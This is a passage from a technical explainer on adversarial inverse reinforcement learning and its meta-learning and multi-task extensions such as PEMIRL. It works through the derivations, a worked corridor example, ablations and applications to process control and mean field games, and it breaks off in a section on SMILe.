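# Meta-learning and multi-task extensions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

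## What is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and why does it struggle with several tasks?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers an expert's goal from recorded demonstrations, such as logs of a robot arm under a skilled operator's control. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how well it serves the goal. An agent can later train against that score, even in surroundings where copying the expert's movements would fail. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed the method for a single task, so every demonstration has to come from an expert with the same goal, which is seldom true of large collections of real behaviour. From 2018 on, researchers extended inverse reinforcement learning, and soon AIRL itself, so that the reward could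 differ from task to task and a model could learn a new task from one or a few demonstrations.

### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as the position and speed of a robot, and takes an action a. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s′, and the reward function assigns the step a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards.

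Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward from demonstrations, assuming that they are near-optimal for that reward. Copying the expert's policy directly is often simpler, but a policy fits only the surroundings in which the expert acted. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that shuts a train line. Commuters re-route, so a record of their old routes is a poor predictor of their new ones. Their preferences over speed, cost and crowding have not changed, and a planner who knows those preferences can work out where people will go. A task here is a reward function, so two commuters who weigh cost against speed differently have different tasks.

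The difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) treated this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. More data of the same kind does not resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward.

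One form of the ambiguity matters more than the rest for AIRL. Take any function h of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward at every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a result called shaping invariance. The added rewards cancel because the agent gains h(s′) on entering a state and loses it again on leaving. Over a long run, only −h of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route from that start. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, positive rescaling is the only other change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation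 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later described the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Shaping is harmless as long as the dynamics do not change. Fu and colleagues built a three-state example to show what happens when they do. From state S, an agent can press button a, which leads to state A, or button b, which leads to state B, and it must then return to S. The true reward is +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. A shaped version instead gives +1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b. Both rewards produce the same behaviour. But if the buttons are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the true reward presses b and still reaches A, while an agent with the shaped reward keeps pressing a and reaches B every time.

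### The maximum-entropy model

Before AIRL can learn anything it needs a model of how a reward gives rise to behaviour, and it takes that model from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a world with deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

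P(τ) ∝ exp(total reward of τ)

Two routes with equal reward are equally likely. A route worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth five points more is about 148 times as likely. The model therefore allows the expert to make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. It also rules out the all-zero reward, which would make every route equally likely and so wouldn't fit demonstrations from an expert heading for a destination. IRL then becomes maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

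Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road map with over 300,000 segments. From these traces, they learned the penalties drivers place on turns and on each mile of each road type. The model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance of trips not used for training, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

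Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when dynamics are random, the simple version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. They describe a later version, maximum causal entropy, that avoids this by letting each action depend only on what the agent knows at the time. In that version, the expert maximises return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The logarithm of the expert's policy π(a|s) then equals the advantage of action a, which is the value of taking a in state s minus the value V(s) of the state itself.

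This cannot be applied directly to a robot because turning the weights into probabilities requires the normalising constant hidden in the "∝" sign, which is the sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. Dynamic programming can compute that sum for a known road map, but it is intractable when movement is continuous and the physics are unknown.

### How AIRL reads a reward from a classifier

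AIRL gets round the sum by training two models against each other, in the manner of a generative adversarial network. One is a policy, which produces trajectories. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that receives single steps and estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert and not from the policy. Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a particular shape:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

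Here f is a learned score, usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The program computes π(a|s) from the policy, so the discriminator learns only f. A step counts as probably expert when exp(f) is greater than π(a|s).

The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D equals π/(exp(f) + π), the ratio D/(1 − D) is exp(f)/π, and so

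log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s)

The first part rewards the policy for steps that score well under f. The second part is larger for less likely actions, so it encourages variety and keeps the policy from settling on a single behavior. Summed over a trajectory, the two parts give the maximum-entropy objective with f in place of the reward.

In each round of training, the policy produces trajectories, the discriminator trains by logistic regression to separate them from the demonstrations, the updated f gives a new reward, and the policy improves against that reward. Fu and colleagues found that a reward from late in training fits the latest policy's samples and can stop penalising behaviour it penalised earlier, which makes it hard to train a new agent on. They reduced the problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds among the negative examples.

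If training converges, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 at every step. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an older, related method, the discriminator is then flat and contains no reward. AIRL's discriminator formula includes the policy π alongside f, so an output of 1/2 forces exp(f) to equal π. f therefore still contains reward information, because it ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the advantage.

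An advantage is still a poor reward to carry elsewhere. It scores each action by what the expert would have done in the training environment, just like the shaped reward that failed when the buttons changed places. One remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. Cao and colleagues studied the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, and Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which dynamics to collect in next, because expert time is expensive. AIRL works with one environment and restricts the form of f instead:

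f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term r(s) is meant to represent the goal, for instance with a high value at the target and a low value elsewhere. The potential h(s) is meant to capture how promising a state is in this particular environment, for instance based on the length of the path around the wall to the target. The difference γh(s′) − h(s) measures the progress made in one step. The discriminator needs both parts to imitate the expert's choices, but after training one can discard h and keep r.

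Restricting the reward to r(s) worked as intended in Fu and colleagues' transfer tests. In small random worlds with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward could depend on the action recovered a shaped one. Fu and colleagues also trained AIRL on a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a GAIL policy transferred without retraining and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore got the ant crawling forwards, but it scored less than half of what the true reward achieved. The restriction also lowered the score on the standard half-cheetah running task, where the environment did not change. State-only AIRL scored 891.9 there, against 1,839.8 for the unrestricted form.

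### When the recovered reward is the true one

Fu and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the split separates goal from shaping exactly. Write R(s) for the true reward and V(s) for the expert's value function. If AIRL reaches its optimal f, then

r(s) = R(s) + constant, and h(s) = V(s) + constant

Adding the same constant to the reward in every state does not change the best policy, so recovering the reward up to a constant counts as reward recovery. This is a stronger result than finding some reward that reproduces the behaviour.

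The theorem requires that both the true reward and the learned reward r depend only on the state. The dynamics must be deterministic, so that a state and an action determine the next state. They must also be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if every state is connected to every other through a chain of links. This condition can fail even in simple environments, such as Gleave and Toyer's example of a grid where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so all the cells reachable in one step from any given cell share a colour, and links never join black cells to white ones. Adding a "stay" action makes the dynamics decomposable.

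It is unclear how often real problems meet these conditions. Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments are decomposable. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the usual benchmarks, simulated robots and Atari games, are decomposable. They add that many environments are random and that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum the theorem assumes. Another premise, easy to overlook when there is only one task, is that a single R produced all the demonstrations.

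### A corridor with two goals

A small example shows what happens when that premise is false. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, with a goal at each end. It has two steps, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay. Of the nine possible walks, one reaches the left end and one reaches the right. Half of the experts get 5 points for being at the left end and nothing for being in any other cell. The other half get the same reward for the right end instead. Rewards are not discounted.

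For an expert who wants the left end, the walk to the left has weight exp(5), about 148.4, and the other eight walks have weight 1 each, so the expert reaches the left end with probability 148.4/156.4, or 95%. The same holds for experts who want the right end, with the directions swapped. If the two groups' walks are pooled in equal numbers, a single reward that fits them all gives about 4.31 points at both ends. Since exp(4.31) is about 74.7, the probability of reaching each end is then 74.7/(74.7 + 74.7 + 7), or 47.8%.

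| Where the walk ends | Experts who want left | Experts who want right | Pooled demonstrations | One shared reward, 4.31 at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 94.9% | 0.6% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Right end | 0.6% | 94.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Elsewhere | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The last two columns agree exactly, so the shared reward perfectly describes the experts as a group. A discriminator could not tell this policy's walks from the experts', and more demonstrations or a larger network would not change anything because there is no error left to remove.

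The shared reward can't tell a new agent which end of the corridor a user wants it to reach. Suppose the user walks to the left end once and wants the agent to do the same. The shared reward takes only the state as input, so this demonstration can't affect it. An agent trained on it reaches the left end 48% of the time and the right end just as often, whereas the correct reward would have taken it to the left end 95% of the time. If the agent starts beside the right-hand goal, it will mostly go there, whatever the user wanted. This happens because there is no single R to recover, not because of the corridor's dynamics, which are deterministic and have a stay action that links all the cells. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) found the same failure in simulated control tasks in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, where plain AIRL learned what they call an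 "average" reward across tasks.

The obvious fix is to give the reward a second input, a task variable m that is either "left" or "right" and stays fixed through an episode. Whether shaping invariance and the recovery theorem still hold with this input would have to be checked separately.

Differences between demonstrators do not always call for such a variable. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of road costs to thousands of taxi trips with different destinations, which worked because each trip's destination was known and included in the problem. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, found something similar in 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A single nonlinear AIRL reward for all ships predicted the moves of unseen vessels 50.9% better than a linear one, by held-out likelihood, and adding a hidden variable for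 each vessel made the prediction 16.5% worse. The state already included the ship's position relative to its goal, along with ice, weather and the vessel's physical characteristics. A shared reward would also work in a corridor where every walker wore a badge marked "left" or "right", but it runs into trouble when the state lacks the information that distinguishes the tasks.

### Three kinds of data, and two kinds of learning

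How the learner gets the value of m depends on how the demonstrations are supplied. In the easiest case, someone has labelled them by task or at least grouped those that share a task, for example by putting walks to the left in one folder and walks to the right in another. The learner can then use these groups to compare recordings. Yu and colleagues object that such groupings assume knowledge of the task distribution and are hard to gather in practice.

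They work instead with unlabelled demonstrations, which Yu and colleagues call unstructured. Each demonstration still serves one task from beginning to end. In the example, the walks from the two folders are now mixed together without task labels, so m is latent and the learner must infer it from the walk itself.

Sometimes the intention changes midway through a recording. A walker might fetch a key from the left end and then carry it to the right, so a single label such as "left" or "right" would be wrong for part of the recording. The model therefore needs a sub-task variable c that can take a new value at any step. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) uses both a task code that holds for the whole episode and a skill that the policy chooses again at each step, and its method learns both from states and actions without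 labels for either. The paper adds the skill layer to make better use of the data, since every recording that contains some leftward walking can help train a "walk left" skill, whatever task it belonged to.

Multi-task learning and meta-learning use such data differently. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once so that it can reuse what they have in common. Tran and colleagues, for instance, pool demonstrations from many agents that act in the same environment with different rewards, so one agent's demonstrations can cover states that another never visited. Meta-learning prepares a learner for tasks that are not in the training set. During meta-training, the learner works through many tasks from some distribution. At meta-testing, it must adapt to a new task from a small amount of data, perhaps a single demonstration. In IRL, this means inferring the new task's reward.

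*Generalize and Guide* (2026) sorts meta-learning methods for IRL into two families. Context-based methods infer a latent variable for the task and feed it to a shared reward function. Gradient-based methods look for good initial reward parameters that need only one gradient step on the new demonstrations. Meta-learning and multi-task learning are not sharply separated in practice. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary multi-task training followed by fine-tuning matched or beat meta-reinforcement learning with less computation.

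## How can one reward function be conditioned on a task the learner must infer?

Yu and colleagues built PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning) for demonstrations without task labels. It adds the task variable m as an input to AIRL's reward and policy, and trains a third network to infer m from a demonstration. After meta-training, a single demonstration of a new task should be enough to obtain a reward that an agent can train on.

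### What PEMIRL has to learn

Yu and colleagues assume a true reward r(s, a, m) and a distribution p(m) over tasks. In a navigation problem, m might be the position of the goal. Each expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for their own task. The tasks share the same states, actions, starting positions and dynamics, and differ only in their reward. The demonstrations are unstructured, and the task behind each one is drawn at random from p(m).

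The learner must use these demonstrations to produce an inference network q(m|τ), which turns a trajectory τ into a probability for each value of m, and a reward function f(s, a, m). Suppose a new expert with task m′ gives one demonstration, and the network infers m̂. The method succeeds if f(s, a, m̂) has the same optimal policies as r(s, a, m′), so m̂ need not equal m′. In the corridor from the previous section, the network could use 1 for "left" and 2 for "right", or the reverse, as long as the reward function uses the same code.

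The learner isn't given p(m) or the dynamics, and it can't get more demonstrations from the experts. As in AIRL, it can run its own policy in the environment any number of times.

### Why an extra input is not enough

The obvious design is to let q supply a value of m and to pass that value to AIRL's discriminator and policy:

D(s, a, m) = exp(f(s, a, m)) / (exp(f(s, a, m)) + π(a|s, m))

Yu and colleagues warn that training could then ignore m. In the corridor example, suppose q labels each walk "left" or "right" at random. Half the walks under each label then end on the left and half on the right. A reward of 4.31 points at both ends, whatever the value of m, fits both groups perfectly. The policy reproduces both groups, the discriminator can do no better than 1/2, and training converges to the same useless reward that plain AIRL finds.

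There is also a good solution, in which q infers the task from the end the walk reached and the reward gives 5 points at the matching end. The discriminator's best output is again 1/2. The adversarial loss is therefore the same for both solutions, so something else has to favour the good one.

### The remedy from imitation learning

Two papers on imitation learning had already dealt with this problem in 2017. Both extended GAIL to demonstrations of mixed behaviour, and both took their remedy from InfoGAN, a method for generating images. The remedy is to reward high mutual information between the code and the behaviour:

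I(m; τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)]

Here E is an average over tasks and trajectories. The quantity measures how much a trajectory reveals about m, and is zero if behaviour doesn't depend on m. In the corridor, a policy that reaches the correct end 95% of the time has a mutual information of 0.62, using natural logarithms. The maximum for two equally likely tasks is log 2, or 0.69.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave the policy a code that stays fixed through an episode and corresponds to m. Computing the mutual information exactly requires the true probability of each code given a trajectory, which is unknown. So they trained a network to guess the code and maximised a lower bound on the mutual information, equal to a constant plus the average log-probability that the network assigns to the correct code. They assumed the distribution of codes was known in advance.

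Li and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right. The network identified the correct side for 81.9% of the experts' steps, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 50% for chance. Plain GAIL never separated the two manoeuvres, and its car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attributed this to a discriminator that scores single steps, so the policy only has to match most steps and not a whole manoeuvre.

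Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, derived nearly the same objective in a different way. They wanted a policy that behaves in many ways when no intention is specified but in only one way once an intention is given. This goal leads to an extra reward for steps from which a network can easily guess the intention. They mixed demonstrations of a simulated two-legged walker running forwards, running backwards and jumping, and shuffled the individual steps to remove information about their order. The policy learned all three behaviours about as well as the experts with the extra reward, but without it the walker jumped whatever the intention. A simulated humanoid trained with the extra reward balanced and ran forwards almost as well as the experts and ran backwards less well, whereas one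 trained without it only balanced.

In one test, Hausman and colleagues gave a robot arm two possible intentions but only one target. They thinned out the expert data to make the intentions easier to learn, and the arm reached the same target by two different routes. This shows a side effect of the extra reward, which encourages any difference in behavior that identifies the intention, even when the demonstrations contain only one task.

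Both methods produce a policy that a user can steer with a code, but not a reward that works in other environments. Their discriminators have GAIL's form, so their output becomes constant once the policy matches the experts, and they don't take the code as an input. PEMIRL applies the same mutual-information idea to AIRL's reward.

### Deriving the objective

For a given task m, the reward f determines the probability p_f(τ|m) of each trajectory τ under the maximum-entropy model. The experts' trajectories follow the distribution p_E(τ|m). Yu and colleagues require two pairs of distributions to match. They measure each match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q), the average of log(P/Q) under P, which is zero only when P and Q are the same.

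1. The reward must explain the experts on every task: the average of KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m)) over tasks is zero.
2. The inference network must be accurate: the average of KL(p_f(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ)) over trajectories is zero. Here p_f(m|τ) is the exact probability of each task given a trajectory, by Bayes' rule.

Among the solutions that meet both conditions, they want the one with the most mutual information between m and the trajectories that f favours. A Lagrangian turns such a problem into a single expression by adding each condition as a penalty with a weight, called a multiplier:

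minimise −I(m; τ) + α · KL₁ + β · KL₂

KL₁ and KL₂ are the averages in conditions 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues set both multipliers to 1. Written out, the first and last terms are then

−I(m; τ) = E[log p(m) − log p_f(m|τ)]

KL₂ = E[log p_f(m|τ) − log q(m|τ)]

Their sum is E[log p(m)] − E[log q(m|τ)]. The exact posterior p_f(m|τ), which would be very hard to compute, has cancelled. E[log p(m)] doesn't depend on any of the networks, so it can go too. This leaves

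maximise −KL₁ + L_info, where L_info = E[log q(m|τ)]

L_info averages over tasks m drawn from p(m) and trajectories τ drawn from p_f(τ|m), which makes trajectories with high reward for the task more likely. It measures how much probability q gives to the task, given the trajectory. In the corridor, L_info is −0.69 for the useless solution, because q does no better than chance, and −0.07 for the good one. L_info therefore separates two solutions that the adversarial loss scores equally.

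If the learner knew the true tasks, condition 1 alone would break the tie. The shared reward of 4.31 points fits the pooled walks, but its KL₁ is 0.62 on walks from experts who all want the left end. However, the learner has only q's guesses at the tasks, and KL₁ falls to zero when those guesses are random. The learner needs the information term because the walks have no task labels.

Setting both multipliers to 1 is convenient, but fixed multipliers do not in general give a solution to the original constrained problem. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2018) make this point in *The Information Autoencoding Family*, which shows that InfoGAN and many other generative models also have objectives of this Lagrangian form with fixed multipliers. A proper dual method would optimise the multipliers too. With fixed multipliers, PEMIRL's training can give up some accuracy in matching the experts for more mutual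 information, which may pull the learned reward away from the true one.

### How the policy stands in for the reward

KL₁ is AIRL's existing loss with m as an extra input, so training the discriminator and policy can minimise it. L_info is harder to optimise because it averages over trajectories drawn from p_f(τ|m). Sampling from that distribution directly would require the normalising constant that AIRL was designed to avoid.

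Yu and colleagues' Lemma 1 gets round this. If the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the discriminator's reward log D − log(1 − D), the policy's trajectories have exactly the distribution p_f(τ|m). To see why, take a fixed starting state s₁ and undiscounted rewards. The optimal maximum-entropy policy satisfies

log π(a|s, m) = f(s, a, m) + V(s′, m) − V(s, m)

where V is the value of a state, including the bonus for randomness. Add this up along a trajectory. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel. What remains is the total of f minus V(s₁, m), and exp(V(s₁, m)) is the missing normalising constant.

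The corridor gives the same result. For an agent that wants the left end, exp(V) is 156.4 at the start and 150.4 after one step to the left. The policy takes the first step left with probability 150.4/156.4, or 96.2%, and the second with probability 148.4/150.4, or 98.7%. The product is 94.9%, the share of walks that reach the left end in the maximum-entropy model.

The argument fails when the dynamics are random. The simple maximum-entropy model then values an action by the logarithm of the average of exp(V(s′)), which gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, whereas a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning uses the average of V(s′). The lemma also requires a fully trained policy, but PEMIRL updates its policy alongside the other networks, so the policy only approximates the fully trained one until training converges.

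Lemma 1 is enough for training q: run the policy with a known m, then adjust q to give that m a higher probability. It isn't enough for training the reward. A change in f changes which trajectories are likely, but a batch of trajectories that the policy has already produced contains no trace of that dependence. Lemma 2 supplies the missing gradient:

gradient of L_info = E[ log q(m|τ) × (G(τ) − average of G(τ′)) ]

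G(τ) is the sum over the trajectory of the gradients of f(s, a, m) with respect to the reward's parameters, and τ′ is another trajectory with the same m. The formula follows from two standard facts. The gradient of an average over a distribution is the average of the quantity times the gradient of the log-probability, and the gradient of the log normalising constant is the average of G. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased when the policy is optimal. In effect, the update raises the reward of trajectories from which q infers the task better than usual and lowers the reward of the others.

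Suppose the corridor's reward is still 4.31 at both ends, but q has started to learn. It gives "left" a probability of 80% after a walk to the left end, 20% after a walk to the right end and 50% after any other walk. For m = "left", the gradient is then about +0.33 for the reward at the left end and −0.34 for the reward at the right end, so the update makes the rewards for the two tasks differ.

But if q gives the same probabilities after every walk, log q(m|τ) is constant and the gradient is zero. As long as the reward is the same for both tasks, q can do no better than this. The useless solution is therefore a stationary point of L_info, despite its low score. A network that starts there has no gradient to move it away, so the initial state of q matters.

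### Meta-training and meta-testing

One obstacle is left. L_info averages over p(m), which the learner doesn't know. Yu and colleagues sample from it indirectly, by picking a demonstration at random and drawing m from q(m|τ). Once training has converged, these values have approximately the right distribution. The full objective is then

min over π, max over f and q: E[log(1 − D)] on the policy's steps + E[log D] on the experts' steps + L_info

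Each round of meta-training goes through these steps:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Infer a value of m for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy with each of these values, keeping m fixed through the episode.
4. Update q to raise L_info, so that it becomes better at recovering the m behind each of the policy's trajectories.
5. Update the reward to raise L_info, using Lemma 2.
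6. Infer m for the second batch, and update the reward again by training the discriminator to separate those expert steps from the policy's.
7. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the discriminator's output.

For step 7 they use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

In meta-testing, the inference network estimates m̂ from one demonstration of the new task. A new policy is then trained by trial and error on the reward f(s, a, m̂), if necessary in an environment with different dynamics. The experimenters score this policy with the true reward, which the learner never receives. One can also skip the retraining and use the policy from meta-training with m̂ as its input, but that policy was trained only under the old dynamics. Yu and colleagues' public code includes both meta-training and retraining under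 new dynamics for a maze task.

Meta-training requires interacting with the environment on all the training tasks, which is wasteful if the user cares about only one. *Generalize and Guide* attributes PEMIRL's 11.0% average success under a fixed training budget to this requirement.

### The form of the reward and the practical choices

PEMIRL splits its reward as AIRL does, with m added to both parts:

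f(s, a, s′, m) = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)

The potential h must depend on m, just as r does, because the cell to the left of the start is promising for an agent that wants the left end of the corridor but not for one that wants the right end. Both r and h are networks with two layers of 32 units.

Yu and colleagues made several further choices that the derivation does not call for:

- They multiplied L_info by 0.1 in all experiments. In the Lagrangian, this is the same as raising α to 10 and leaving β at 1, so matching the experts counts for ten times as much as before. (Their appendix describes it as a change to β, but the unknown posterior cancels only when β is 1.)
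- They pretrained the inference network. An imitation method, which they call Meta-IL, first trained q together with a policy that copies the demonstration from which q inferred m. The copying policy does better when m contains information about the task, so q is already informative when PEMIRL starts. The reward's gradient from L_info is then not stuck at zero. The policy itself started from random parameters.
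- They added an imitation loss with a weight of 0.01, which raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions under the inferred m. They report that it speeds up policy training.
- They kept older policy samples as negative examples for the discriminator, as in AIRL.

The user also has to choose the dimension of m. In a maze where the correct dimension was three, PEMIRL's return was −10.58 with one, −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five, so a wrong guess did little harm.

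### Would the discriminator use m anyway?

A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2019 paper doubted that the information term was necessary. A discriminator benefits from any input that helps it distinguish experts from the policy. If it uses m, the policy must also use m, or the discriminator will detect the difference. The reviewer suggested dropping the term and letting the training signals of the discriminator and policy flow back into q. The result would resemble a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code.

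This is a good objection to the reasoning that PEMIRL inherited. In Li and colleagues' method, the discriminator never receives the code, so the adversarial loss doesn't push the policy to use it. PEMIRL's discriminator does receive m. If q labels the corridor walks well, the discriminator can easily detect a policy that ignores m, because a step towards the right end under the label "left" almost certainly comes from the policy. But m doesn't help the discriminator if q labels the walks at random, so the objection holds only if something other than L_info would make q informative and keep it so.

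Yu and colleagues tested the term by removing it in Point-Maze-Shift, a task in which a simulated point must get past a barrier to reach a goal. The learner sees one demonstration of a new goal, then the barrier moves to the other side, and a new policy must train on the inferred reward. Returns are negative because they penalise distance from the goal.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Average return |
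|---|---|
| PEMIRL without the information term | −39.24 ± 3.48 |
| PEMIRL with the information term | −14.13 ± 1.21 |

An expert in the same maze scores about −5. In the paper's main experiment, plain AIRL, which has no task variable, scored −29.07, so inferring m without the information term was apparently worse than having no m. PEMIRL scored −9.04 in that experiment, about five points better than in the ablation, but this variation between runs is small compared with the 25-point effect of removing the term.

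The ablation shows that PEMIRL as built needs the term, at least in this maze, but it is weaker evidence against the reviewer's alternative. In the published algorithm, only step 4 updates the inference network q, and it does so through L_info. Removing the term therefore also ends q's training after its initial imitation phase, so some of the damage may come from q staying fixed while the policy and reward kept changing. The reviewer's version would instead train q through the discriminator and the policy.

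### Reuse in process control and in large populations

Other researchers have adopted the method with few changes. Chen and colleagues based their hierarchical method on this type of context-based learning, partly because it can learn from data from an older policy or an expert. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies PEMIRL's objective and training loop to chemical plants, where years of records mix several modes of operation.

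In one test by Lin and colleagues, a simulated bioreactor runs in two modes, and the controller sets the light and the inflow to maximize the product at the end of a batch. They shuffled 2,112 expert trajectories of 20 samples each and removed the mode labels. The trained controller reproduced the distinct operating profile of each mode, with slightly lower rewards than the expert. But the modes differ only in a constant of the reaction, and the true reward is the same in both. The latent variable therefore had to separate two sets of dynamics, although PEMIRL's derivation assumes that the dynamics are identical across tasks. The result is useful evidence that the method can sort mixed trajectories, but it doesn't show whether the method can infer different goals. Their second test comes closer to showing this because the goal itself changes, with the target temperature of a stirred-tank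 reactor set to either 90 °C or 86 °C.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to very large populations of agents. Modelling every interaction between thousands of taxi drivers, for example, is infeasible because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A mean field game instead represents the population by a distribution μ, the share of agents in each state, and models how one representative agent interacts with it. The agent's reward and dynamics depend on μ as well as on its own state and action. In equilibrium, the agent's policy is the best response to μ, and a population that follows this policy produces μ.

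Earlier IRL methods for these games assume that all agents share one reward function. Chen and colleagues allow the reward to vary by letting each value of a variable m define a separate game with identical agents. The existing proofs that an equilibrium exists and is unique apply to each of these games, whereas they would have to be redone for a game with several types of agent. The reward, the policy and the mean field depend on m, but the dynamics and the initial distribution of agents don't. Because the games are separate, an agent with m = 1 responds only to a population of agents with m = 1, so the model can't represent two types of taxi driver who compete for the same passengers.

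The derivation follows PEMIRL's, with the same two matching conditions and both multipliers set to 1. The new difficulty is that the learner can't observe the mean field for each m, because it doesn't know which demonstration belongs to which m. Chen and colleagues estimate each mean field by counting how often the demonstrations visit each state at each time, weighting every demonstration by the probability q(m|τ). The inference network q therefore affects the estimated mean field, and through it the fit to the experts. Unlike in PEMIRL, q thus receives a training signal from the matching term as well as the information term.

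They tested the method on three simulated games, each with two equally likely values of m:

| Game | Choice at each step | What m sets | Values of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus infection | Keep distance or go out | Cost of keeping distance | 0.5 and 1 |
| Malware spread | Do nothing or clean the machine | Basic cost of being infected | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Product quality | Invest or not | Cost of investing | 0.2 and 0.5 |

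Over ten runs, the policies trained on the inferred rewards stayed close to the experts' policies and earned nearly the same return. Two earlier methods for mean field games showed large deviations, as expected, because neither has a variable for the task. Each game had only two values of m, so the demonstrations at test time came from tasks the learner had already seen. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can separate mixed tasks and learn a reward for each, but it doesn't test adaptation to a new task.

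In the last test, Chen and colleagues used a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens, divided into a 10-by-10 grid. They assumed two kinds of driver preference, inferred the rewards, and compared the resulting policy with the best policy under an existing economic model of the taxi trade. Average profit per driver was 2.3% to 3.4% higher, depending on the cap on prices, and 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers were served. At the lowest cap, the gain was about 13 cents a ride. The profits were simulated on real demand and calculated with a profit function that already includes the two assumed preferences, so they don't show that real drivers fall into two such groups.

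## What changes when demonstrations are already grouped by task?

PEMIRL needs its information term because the inference network could otherwise label ungrouped demonstrations at random. Grouping the demonstrations by task removes this risk. For example, if one group contains walks to the left end of a corridor and another contains walks to the right end, a learner can use one walk from a group as a description of the task and a second walk from the same group as an example of what the expert does.

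Researchers have used demonstrations grouped by task in context-based methods, which infer a code for the task, and in gradient-based methods, which fine-tune a learned starting point.

### Matching the experts in a given context

Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, took the context-based route. A context C can be anything that describes a task, such as an instruction or an image of the goal, but in their experiments it is always one or more demonstrations. The environment E, meaning the starting states and the dynamics, may also differ between tasks. Write ρ_π(s, a|C, E) for how often the policy, given C, takes action a in state s, and ρ_exp(s, a|C, E) for the same frequency among the experts. The objective is

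minimise over π: average over C and E of KL(ρ_π(s, a|C, E) ‖ ρ_exp(s, a|C, E))

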